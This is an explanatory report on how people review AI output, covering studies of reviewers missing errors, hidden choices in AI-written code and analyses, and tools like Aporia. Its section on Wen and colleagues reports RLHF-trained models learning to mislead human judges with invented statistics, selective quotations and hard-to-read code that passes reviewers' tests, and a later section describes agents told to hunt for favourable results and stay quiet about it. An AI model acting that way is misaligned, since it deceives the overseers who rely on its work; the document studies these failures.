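| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training | All judgments that were wrong, before and after training |
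|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, automatic substitute | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the first and third increases in approvals as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. Both rates rose by about 60% relative to where they started, although the models had barely improved at the tasks.

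In the first reading experiment, people chose between two answers and got 58.5% of their judgments wrong after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Reviewers made more mistakes after the model was trained, but not because they put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training. For programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible reviewers could not have produced the whole effect.

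#### How the programs fooled people

In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests for each program, usually with simple inputs. The researchers therefore imitated human judgment by rewarding the programming model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward matched people's ratings nearly as well as one person's ratings matched another's.

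Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer tried, but after training they could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests. In one example, the trained model's program was more convincing than the untrained model's but less correct. It passed every test the reviewers had written but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

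The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branches and loops, so reviewers gave up following the logic and relied on their tests, which the model was good at passing. Reviewers also tended to look first for familiar mistakes, such as asking for an item beyond the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those.

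On the reading questions, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which people found easy to notice. The trained model was more consistent, but it supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and its mistakes in causal reasoning were subtler.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

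#### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the reading task. The training software cut the stories so short that the model usually could not have worked out the answer. They estimate that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the necessary information, based on GPT-4o's comparison of the full and shortened stories. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

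A model in that position can learn to be persuasive but not to be correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models each settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it for about 98% of questions. The original study's first author told them that the reward model wasn't shown the story because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

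They then restored the missing text, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step before answering. With these changes, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result.

They attribute the original result to the missing text. However, when they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore account for part of the difference.

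They did not repeat the human study, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings. They did find milder problems in the programming task. The software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This limit may have led the model to write dense code that people found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism of the training code does not change the fact that people approved 65.1% of the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment. That result shows how badly people can do when a model argues fluently for something false. But it now looks doubtful that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, at least to the extent that the original figures suggested. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead, and they mention that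 this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Doctors already review AI drafts as part of their work. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* that nearly 90% of American health systems have online portals where patients can write to their care teams. Several large systems have introduced tools that draft the replies.

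Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each saw 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies. Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

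According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors in the drafts. If that range applies to each of the four drafts, only 25 to 35% of the doctors dealt with the errors adequately. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload.

Doctors sent 35 to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. That is seven to nine doctors out of 20 for a typical draft, so several others must have edited a flawed message without fixing the error. This is a problem for anyone who uses editing as a measure of careful review, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggested, because a doctor can soften the greeting and still miss the wrong medical advice.

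Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one message containing an error. That figure depends heavily on how many flawed drafts each doctor saw. Even a doctor with a 70% chance of catching each error would miss at least one of four errors about three-quarters of the time.

We can't infer from the simulation how often real patients receive such errors, because the doctors knew that the patients were fictitious and more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed. Doctors in ordinary practice also ignore most drafts. Hu and colleagues describe three trials in working clinics in which staff used 12% to 20% of AI drafts, although the rate rose to about 36% during one trial's follow-up. In that trial, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

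Some of the drafts they keep could seriously harm patients. In another experiment in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% of AI drafts answering invented questions from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, a clinic that answers hundreds of messages a week could send dangerous replies even if its staff missed only a modest share of the errors.

### Which errors people miss

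Emergency doctors did much better at catching one invented fact. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a system that drafts the notes doctors write when patients leave. The researchers audited 50 drafts and found one made-up statement, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each edited that draft. Five removed the false claim, and the least experienced doctor left it in.

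The five-out-of-six result comes from a single error and six people, so it is weak evidence of how often doctors catch invented facts in general. It does show that invented facts are easy to catch when, as here, the claim is specific and concerns something that either happened to the patient or did not.

Wen and colleagues' reviewers also had the passage, so they could check for invented evidence, but they had only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The reviewers could search for a quotation, but they could not read the whole passage to see whether the model had picked its evidence selectively.

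Logic errors are harder to look up. Someone reviewing code with the shared-list bug has to work out what the program will do when a user changes one of the lists. They can't confirm the error in a reference manual, because the same line of code would be right for some other purpose. When reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study could not follow a program's logic, they ran tests instead, which covered only the cases they had thought of.

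*For the record*, a review of AI systems that write clinical notes from conversations, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to notice what is missing. Omissions may also be common. The audit of emergency drafts found six omissions and one confabulation.

The emergency researchers thought the omissions were probably unimportant. They found that 21 of 36 notes (58%) written by hand by the same six doctors left out the same item. That is a fair reason to doubt that the items were vital. But people can share blind spots, as Panko's groups showed, and most doctors are likely to overlook an item in a draft if most of them also forget to write it down.

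More time doesn't make errors that depend on specialist knowledge easier to see, because a reviewer can look up a rule only if she suspects it exists. The contractors who did not know a particular Python library had nearly an hour and access to manuals, and still missed bugs that involved it.

Errors may also be easier to catch when they make a sentence read oddly. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than the doctors achieved with AI-drafted messages. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, while a language model's errors usually appear in fluent sentences. This may explain part of the difference, though the tasks and reviewers also differed.

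### Why the hit rates cannot be averaged

It is tempting to put these results together and conclude that people catch about half of all errors. The rates measure different things:

| Study | Reviewers | Time for each item | What counted as catching the flaw | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panko | 60 students | Unhurried | Finding the planted error | 63% |
| OpenAI, summaries | People without AI help | Not comparable | Spotting the intended flaw | 27% |
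| McAleese and colleagues | Experienced contractors | About 50 minutes | Mentioning the inserted bug | Well below both AI models |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 experienced readers | 3 minutes | Not endorsing the wrong answer | 59% before training, 35% after |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 students | 10 minutes | Not endorsing the wrong program | 70% before training, 52% after |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | Not comparable | Correcting the draft before sending it | About 25–35% |

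The reading figures in the table come from the experiment that used ratings of similar arguments.

McAleese and colleagues counted a bug as caught only if the contractor identified the specific one that someone had inserted, so rejecting the code for another reason was a miss. Wen and colleagues counted a wrong program as caught if the reviewer reported confidence of 50% or less in it, whatever her reason, so being unsure was enough.

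Guessing also helps in some experiments and not in others. A person who guesses between two answers will reject about half of the wrong ones, but a doctor has to find a medical error in a letter before she can remove it. The 35% for reading after training was therefore worse than chance, while the doctors' similar rate of 25 to 35% meant they were finding some real errors.

The studies also set different tasks. Panko's students knew they were inspecting a spreadsheet for errors, while Biro and colleagues' doctors were answering patients' questions, and checking the draft was only part of that work. People who are looking for errors are likely to catch a larger share of them than people who are trying to finish their work.

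Then there is the choice of flaws. McAleese and colleagues deliberately made their inserted bugs difficult, while their natural bugs had the opposite bias.

Most of these figures also come without a false-alarm rate, so they don't distinguish skill at spotting errors from general caution. For the doctors, researchers would need to know how often each one changed medical content that was already correct. McAleese and colleagues did count nitpicks and invented problems, so they could tell that a longer list of complaints was not always a better review.

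Hit rates can be compared within a study, where the reviewers, the time limit and the scoring stay the same. The rise of 24.1 percentage points in Wen and colleagues' study and the improvement from 27% to 45% in OpenAI's are both within-study comparisons. They show that a model's training and the help a reviewer has can each change the hit rate by nearly 20 points or more.

Newer models have replaced all those named in these experiments. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, and Wen and colleagues used small models built on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. Biro and colleagues' results appeared in April 2025, so their AI drafts also predate the 2026 models. None of the studies measured how often people catch errors in a 2026 model's output, and none asked people to find errors in a legal document or an AI-generated data analysis.

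Reviewers could catch a larger or smaller share of the errors newer models make. If these models make fewer easily noticed mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors will be hard to spot, and equally skilled reviewers will catch a smaller share overall. If the models state their assumptions and show their sources, reviewers may have more to check against and catch a larger share. Rates from older models don't show which effect is larger.

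## Why people overlook the choices an AI system made for them

A reviewer can often catch an error because it conflicts with something she can check. For example, a percentage may not match the spreadsheet, or a splint in a discharge note may not match what the doctor remembers. A structural choice may not conflict with anything. When the gym manager's AI system counted paused members as members who stayed, its cancellation rates, chart and text were all consistent with the spreadsheet. They would have been just as consistent if it had counted paused members as lost, though the rates would have been different.

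To question the choice, the manager has to realise that the analysis needed a rule for paused members, think of a different rule, and suspect that it would change the answer. She has to do this from her own knowledge, because the output includes only the rule the system chose.

Sometimes a choice appears in the code of an analysis but not in the written report, which *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) calls a "silent decision". If the manager's two-page report didn't mention the 212 deleted rows, she couldn't learn about the deletion by rereading it. Someone who read the code could find it, but a line that removes rows with no joining date looks like routine tidying.

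### How many choices a short program contains

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) tried to count these choices in code. It defines an assumption as implicit if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the program behave differently for some input.

For example, a common interview question asks for a program that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered in seven lines, which contained four implicit assumptions:

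- The program returns the positions of the two numbers, not the numbers themselves.
- It stops at the first pair it finds, as if there could be only one.
- It returns an empty list when no pair exists, where another program might report an error.
- It uses extra memory to run faster.

A reviewer who tests the program on a list with one matching pair will see a correct answer and may never think about lists with two pairs or none.

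Wu's collection has 180 programs, averaging about 11 lines each. They contain 676 listed assumptions, or 3.8 per program, and every program has at least two. He sorts them into six categories:

| Category | What the system settles | Programs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Which inputs the program expects and checks for | 86% |
| Error policy | What happens when something goes wrong | 81% |
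| Performance | Which method to use, and what to trade for speed | 76% |
| Data format | What form the answer takes | 75% |
| Persistence | Where the program keeps information, and for how long | 4% |
| Security | How it handles passwords, access and similar matters | 3% |

The last two categories are rare partly because Wu took 150 of his tasks from two standard sets of programming exercises, and none of those tasks involved storage or security. All the examples of these two categories came from 30 tasks he wrote himself.

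The categories group choices by what they are about, not by whether they are acceptable. One of Wu's examples, a login system that stores passwords using MD5, is an error because attackers can break MD5. Returning positions instead of numbers is a defensible alternative for one user but a context mismatch for another whose program expects the numbers.

The figure of 3.8 is approximate. GPT-4o listed the assumptions, and people checked only the 111 from Wu's own 30 tasks. Two developers, one of them an author, judged 109 of these genuine after settling their disagreements. This check could remove false entries but not find missing ones, so the true number may be higher. It also depends on how finely one divides a program into choices.

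Wu tested whether AI models, not people, could find the assumptions. The models were much better at recognising that a program contained a certain kind of choice than at identifying the choice. His best combination of open-source models scored 0.82 out of 1 on the first task and 0.66 on the second.

### Different conclusions from the same data

In data analysis, choices like these can change the conclusion. Researchers first showed this with human analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known case, a 2018 study in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

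The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means dark-skinned and light-skinned players had equal odds of a red card. According to Balaji and colleagues, the ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Someone who read only one team's report would have had little reason to suspect that another team had found something so different.

In a later study, 73 teams analysed the same data to answer the same question about immigration. The organisers then recorded the choices they could identify in the teams' work. Balaji and colleagues report that these choices explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. So even researchers who had all the analyses and were looking for consequential choices could not account for most of the disagreement.

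Bertran and colleagues ran a similar study with AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the exact quantity to estimate, then did the whole analysis alone. One dataset was the football data, and the others came from METR's trial of AI coding tools and a long-running survey of American voters. A separate AI auditor read the complete record of each run and rejected those with serious failings, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

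The runs that passed still disagreed. Agents used the voter survey to test whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Some valid runs found that they do, and others found the reverse. The agents had adjusted for different numbers of other factors, used different kinds of regression, calculated uncertainty differently, and differed on whether to combine election years.

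The researchers also varied the persona in the agents' instructions. One persona was neutral, a sceptical one described the hypothesis as probably false, and a third described it as probably true. The other two were more aggressive and told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis. The stronger of these also told it to keep quiet about doing so. Compared with the sceptical persona, the most aggressive one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and by 66 points on METR's data.

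Those large shifts came from telling an agent to hunt for a result. The difference between the sceptical persona and the merely hopeful one was modest. So a manager who mentions she expects the emails to have worked will probably not change the answer much, but one who keeps asking for a better result might.

The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive persona and 23% of the neutral runs. This narrowed the gap between the personas but didn't close it. Unlike the auditor, a person who receives only the final report can't check the record for signs of a search.

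Calling these runs "defensible" means only that an AI auditor approved them. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models that did the analyses. In fewer than 1% of runs, an agent got the direction of its finding backwards, and the auditor did not consistently catch the mistake. So some of the disagreement among approved runs may come from errors the auditor missed.

#### One choice behind most of the disagreement

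In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents a decade of trading records for a fund that follows the American stock market. One task was to estimate how fast trading volume had changed. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and this choice explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents that used the same unit, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a point.

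Both units are normal, so a report that gives the yearly growth in trading volume as a percentage looks complete even if it leaves out that the other unit gives a very different figure.

Other AI agents then reviewed the analyses in writing, and the first agents revised them, but the estimates remained almost as spread out as before. This would be expected if reviewers judge each analysis on its own merits, since neither unit is wrong. The estimates converged substantially only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, and Gao and Xiao attribute this convergence largely to imitation.

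Different Claude models have been found to have stable preferences for particular measures. A user who runs the same model twice and gets the same answer may therefore have learned only that the model makes the same choice each time.

### How one result changes people's beliefs

In the second half of their study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how people respond to one valid result when other valid ones exist. They recruited 48 novice analysts who were familiar with statistical methods but not expert enough to work out the range of possible analyses themselves.

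Each participant considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chances of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses based on choices that experts considered defensible. The results ranged from negative to positive.

Participants first used a scale to mark the answer they thought most likely and show how uncertain they were. For one question, they then saw a single analysis, with its result, an explanation of its methods and the code. Its result was always the lowest or highest of the nine. For the other question, they saw several analyses side by side, with a grid of the choices that distinguished them. Half the participants saw three (the lowest, median and highest) and half saw all nine. Everyone then marked their beliefs again without being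 able to look back at the results.

#### Weight of advice

The main measure was weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards a result as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) ÷ (displayed result − initial belief)

Suppose the gym manager guesses that the emails cut cancellations by 5%. The AI system then reports 20%, and she changes her estimate to 14%. She has moved 9 of a possible 15 points, so her weight of advice is 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the result, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If she had also seen two other analyses and settled on 8%, her weight for the 20% result would be 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2.

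The measure can give extreme values when someone's first guess is close to the result. If the manager starts at 19%, sees 20% and ends at 22%, her weight of advice is 3 ÷ 1, or 3, even though she moved only three points. The experiment produced some large outliers, and the researchers removed all values below −0.5 or above 1.5. They acknowledge that they had not planned to do this when they preregistered the study. Removing these values was one of several defensible choices, and a different cutoff might have given a somewhat different result.

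#### What changed when people saw alternatives

Participants gave less weight to extreme results when they saw more than one analysis. The standardised effect was −0.63, very large on the researchers' scale. In the example's units, the average weight fell by 0.28 (uncertainty interval 0.15 to 0.41). Participants' final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine results.

But seeing several results barely reduced their certainty. The range of answers they considered plausible was only slightly wider than after they had seen one result, and the data are compatible with no difference. Some participants said afterwards that they had become more uncertain, but others had settled on the median or tried to work out which analysis was correct. One said they had picked the analysis closest to what they already believed.

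Seeing alternatives also took more effort. Participants spent over two minutes longer on the results. On a nine-point scale, they rated the task as 0.67 points more complex and the presentation as 0.41 points more demanding. The evidence that they put more effort into understanding the analysis was weaker.

Nine analyses gave little more benefit than three. The estimated reduction in the weight on extreme results was slightly larger with nine, but every comparison between three and nine was too uncertain to rule out no difference. The researchers also chose the three from all nine results, taking the lowest, median and highest. Three picked at random from nine would include both extremes only one time in twelve, so a user who asks an AI system for three analyses shouldn't expect the same benefit.

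#### Whether people think of alternatives themselves

The researchers also asked participants what they would do next. Six suggested a specific alternative, such as a particular statistical model or another factor to adjust for. Ten more wanted to change the model or the factors but did not say how. One of these said they would try different approaches but, being "kind of rusty", couldn't name any.

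The remaining 32 of the 48 didn't propose changing either. Some of them may have had ideas they didn't mention, since the question was open-ended and came near the end of each task. Experienced statisticians would presumably have named more alternatives, but many people ask an AI system for an analysis because they lack that experience.

#### Anchoring or reasonable learning

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues interpret the results as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, and they count giving heavy weight to an extreme result as over-reliance. But participants who saw only one analysis couldn't know it was extreme. A novice with only a vague first guess has good reason to move towards an analysis of real data, and this experiment can't distinguish that from anchoring. It does show that a valid result can mislead people who see it alone, even if they reason well.

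The researchers also deliberately chose an extreme result as the single result, to find out whether the effect existed. An AI system that picked one of the nine analyses at random would pick the lowest or highest only two times in nine, and a user who saw the median would have moved towards the middle of the range anyway. The average harm from seeing one result is therefore probably smaller than the experiment suggests. Many questions also give much the same answer however one analyses them, unlike the two in this study.

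### Asking programmers to make the decisions

If people rarely think of alternatives on their own, an AI system could ask them about the alternatives before it starts work. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant that does this. A user gives Aporia a goal, and it asks yes-or-no questions about how the program should behave, giving reasons for both answers. It keeps the user's answers in an editable list and writes tests to check the code against them.

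The paper's example is a website for reviewing conference papers. An ordinary AI agent might write a plan that includes hiding reviewers' names from authors. A user could easily approve this sensible rule without wondering whether to hide authors' names from reviewers as well. When Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' names, the user has to think about who should see what. In the example, this reminds him that he wants to hide both groups' names.

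Fourteen programmers, six professionals and eight students, added features to a conference website using Aporia and Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding agent. Each programmer spent 25 minutes with each assistant, and both assistants used the same model. One task was to control who could see which details of a paper, and the other was to show administrators a ranked list of eligible reviewers.

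Afterwards, without access to the code or the website, the programmers described the rules they had implemented. The researchers compared each description with what the code did:

| | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules described per programmer | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described rules that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Behaviours in the code that the programmer did not describe | 1.7 | 2.6 |

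One programmer wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing, when in fact they could open the PDF. Such contradictions were less common with Aporia. The averages in the table imply a reduction of about 60%. Kasibatla and colleagues estimate 79%, using a statistical model that accounts for the task and the order in which people used the assistants.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to overlooked choices. For example, one programmer's code listed reviewers alphabetically, but their description didn't mention any ranking. Such omissions were less common with Aporia, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 14 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. An omission also doesn't prove that someone overlooked a behaviour, because they might have known about it and not bothered to write it down.

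The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. Aporia users most often said the assistant's questions had made them realise there was a decision to make, while Claude Code users mostly relied on what they already knew. Nine of the 14 said Aporia had raised points they had not considered.

The researchers' survey had a similar effect on some people using Claude Code. Seven expressed doubts about their design when they had to describe it. One realised only then that papers have different statuses and users have different roles, and said they had not been careful enough when approving the plan. The information had been available while they worked, but nobody had asked them about it.

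However, asking users questions doesn't guarantee that they will think about the answers. One programmer admitted to clicking "yes" on some questions without thinking deeply, and others found some irrelevant or too obvious. Aporia's questions can also miss something important, which the user then has to think of without help. Because Aporia combines questions with a list of decisions and tests, the study can't show how much the questions alone contributed.

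### Whether unnoticed choices matter

Overlooking a choice may do no harm if all the options are acceptable. A manager doesn't need to know that her chart could have been green, and a user searching a list of twenty numbers won't notice which search method the program uses. People delegate work partly to avoid making these decisions. At Wu's rate, a 1,000-line program would contain about 350 choices. Even if larger programs settle some choices once and then repeat them, reviewing every one would remove much of the benefit of delegating.

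Unnoticed choices are sometimes harmless. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents one human team's documented method from the football study, and the agents had to make any choices the team had left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, and none of the unstated choices changed the conclusion.

But the gym manager can't know that every option is acceptable until she or someone else has considered them. If the rule for paused members doesn't suit her gym, she will report the wrong cancellation rate to her accountants. Similarly, the programmer who thought outsiders could see nothing would not have called open access to the PDFs acceptable.

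The reply also fails for choices that are hard to change later, like the design of the booking service. The login system in Wu's example records who is logged in only in the computer's working memory, so everyone would have to log in again whenever the program restarted. By the time anyone complained, other parts of the service might depend on the login system working this way.

Even in very short programs, the code for one choice can be tied to the code for another. Wu had an AI model change one assumption in each of his 180 programs by rewriting only the lines that seemed to depend on it. About 17% of the revised programs then contained basic errors that stopped them from compiling, mostly because the change had disrupted code tied to another assumption. The model avoided these errors when it rewrote the whole program or could edit any part of it, but it also changed more of the code. That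 hardly matters in a program of 11 lines, but in a large system it leaves more to review.

#### Picking the result first

Unnoticed choices can mislead even when each one is defensible, if someone picked the analysis for its result. Suppose the company that sells the gym its email software wants to show that the emails worked, and a third of all defensible analyses support that claim. If the company asks an AI system for five independent analyses, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one favourable report (1 − (2/3)⁵). It can then send the manager that report and delete the others.

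The manager could check the report thoroughly and find no errors, because it contains none. To notice the choice made for her, she would need to know that there were four other analyses and what they found. Bertran and colleagues argue that people who publish AI-generated analyses should therefore disclose their prompts and show the results of alternative methods. Running five analyses used to take weeks of an analyst's time, which limited how often companies did it, but Gao and Xiao ran all 150 of their agents, including the reviews and revisions, in about 25 hours for $1,558.

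Gao and Xiao also used AI agents to test the conclusions of ten published studies in management, finance and economics. The agents listed alternative methods, judged which were valid and ran them on the studies' data. Most findings kept their direction under most of the valid alternatives, but many lost statistical significance. In two studies, none of the valid alternatives gave a significant result in the published direction.

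The published papers mostly did not mention the choices that could most easily overturn their conclusions. Five of the ten claimed that their results were robust, but those claims did not hold up on the papers' own data. The researchers may have overlooked the same choices as their readers, so this doesn't show that they picked methods to get the results they wanted. They might also dispute some of the verdicts, because AI agents decided which methods were valid and, in three of the papers, rejected the researchers' main choice.

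## Whether judging an output is harder than writing the prompt

The gym manager typed one sentence and got back two pages that she had to judge. Someone who thinks judging was the harder task could give five reasons:

1. An artefact settles many more decisions than the prompt.
2. The reviewer needs a standard to judge those decisions by, and she may not have one.
3. She has to make many separate judgements, so even a low error rate adds up.
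4. A polished artefact is no longer a sign that someone took care over it.
5. A bad prompt usually shows in the result, while a missed flaw may never come to light.

"Harder" could mean that a task takes longer, needs more knowledge or goes wrong more often, and a task can be hard in one of these ways but not the others. Checking fifty figures against a spreadsheet is slow but needs little knowledge. An accountant may spot a wrong tax rule in seconds, though most people would miss it.

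### One prompt, many possible artefacts

Suppose a task involves 12 independent yes-or-no decisions and the prompt fixes four of them. The other eight can go either way, so 2⁸, or 256, different outputs satisfy the prompt. The AI system delivers one of them. Each further decision the user fixes halves the number of possible outputs.

If the decisions are independent, the reviewer can confirm the four she asked for and consider the other eight one at a time. She then has 12 judgements to make rather than 256, compared with four instructions in the prompt. Some of the eight won't matter to her, and with the rest, the hard part is often noticing that they exist.

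Mathematicians who translate theorems into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, have to make choices that the original text leaves open. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. They found that authors sometimes rely on unstated conventions. A "solution" of a differential equation, for example, can mean a classical solution or one of several weaker kinds. Specialists may know which one the author meant, but the Lean version has to use one definition.

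An artefact therefore contains more decisions than a short prompt, but no more than a complete specification would. To write that specification, a user would have to think of all 12 decisions in advance. That could be harder than noticing them afterwards, because she would have no draft to look at.

### Judging without a standard of comparison

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a toast for a friend's retirement party. Someone who writes the toast herself has to decide how long and how funny it should be, and whether to mention golf. By the time she has a draft, she has views on all of this and can tell where the draft falls short. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" skips this planning and starts by evaluating a finished draft.

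The gulf of envisioning consists of three gaps. A user may not know how to turn her goal into a task that the system can do (the capability gap), how to word the instructions (the instruction gap), or what to expect from the output (the intentionality gap). The intentionality gap is the one that makes judging hard, because a user who has not worked out what she wants will struggle to say whether the system could do better, or how. Subramonyam and colleagues expect such users to over-rely on the system and to fixate on its first draft, making small improvements when a different approach would suit them better.

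They distinguish this from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which clearer feedback can narrow. A thermometer in each compartment would have made Norman's refrigerator easier to judge. But if a user asks for a toast without having formed an intention for it, no instrument can check whether the toast matches what they intended.

The argument is theoretical, and most of the evidence behind it is about making things. In one study that Subramonyam and colleagues cite, artists who spent longer handling and rearranging objects before drawing them produced more original pictures. This suggests that developing an intention improves the work, but the study didn't measure how well people judge work made by someone else.

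A draft can also help the user form a standard. She may be unable to describe the toast she wants but know immediately that the golf joke is wrong. Reading the draft won't easily remind her of the story about Taylor that it left out, though.

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analyses both prompting and judging outputs in terms of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. A user writing a prompt has to be aware of her goals and break the task into parts. When she judges the output, she needs to know how far to trust her own judgement. Her confidence should match her accuracy overall, and it should be higher when she is right than when she is wrong. A reviewer who feels 80% sure of every judgement and is right 80% of the time meets only the first requirement, because her confidence doesn't help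 her find the 20% she got wrong.

Tankelevitch and colleagues treat both prompting and judging as demanding, and they don't rank them. In one chess experiment they cite, how much people relied on an AI system's advice depended on their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the system. That system did not write long documents.

### Twenty judgements in a row

Suppose an analysis has 20 steps, and a reviewer judges each step correctly 95% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, her chance of judging all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or roughly 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, she would have to judge each step correctly about 99.7% of the time.

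If exactly one step is flawed, she catches it 95% of the time, so the 36% is not her chance of catching a flawed analysis. If every step is sound, she has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. With five flaws, her chance of catching them all falls to 77%, and it would be about 8% if her hit rate were only 60%.

A reviewer's accuracy may also fall as she goes on. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe research in which people accepted answers they were less sure of the longer they spent on a reasoning problem, even though they could have replied "I don't know". That research didn't involve reviewing AI output, but a reviewer 40 pages into a report could easily do the same.

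One missed flaw can spoil later steps that are otherwise sound. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had largely produced. It withdrew three the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for checks that are still undone when someone builds on an AI contribution. The debt grows with each further claim that depends on that contribution.

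They also warn against using an output's length to estimate how much work it will take to judge. A brief answer, such as one sentence about why customers left, may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, so it can be harder to check than twenty steps of arithmetic. A specialist can also assess a long summary quickly if the material is familiar.

The same arithmetic applies to prompts. A user who has to state 20 requirements and words each one adequately 95% of the time also gets them all right only 36% of the time. But most people don't write prompts with 20 requirements.

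### Polished work and the AI Fluency Index

When people wrote reports themselves, a tidy layout and fluent prose took time, and an author who spent that time had probably checked the figures too. Polish was therefore some evidence of careful work, though never a reliable sign of it. An AI system can format a careless analysis as neatly as a careful one, and some kinds of training can make its errors more persuasive.

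The speed of an answer may also mislead people. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to believe an answer if it appeared sooner after the question. They suggest, as an idea for researchers to test, that fast, fluent AI output could make users more confident in the output and in their own ability to evaluate it.

Poor presentation has also become an unreliable sign that a result is wrong. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Yet Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, so a mathematician who rejected a manuscript for its bad prose might have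 discarded a good proof.

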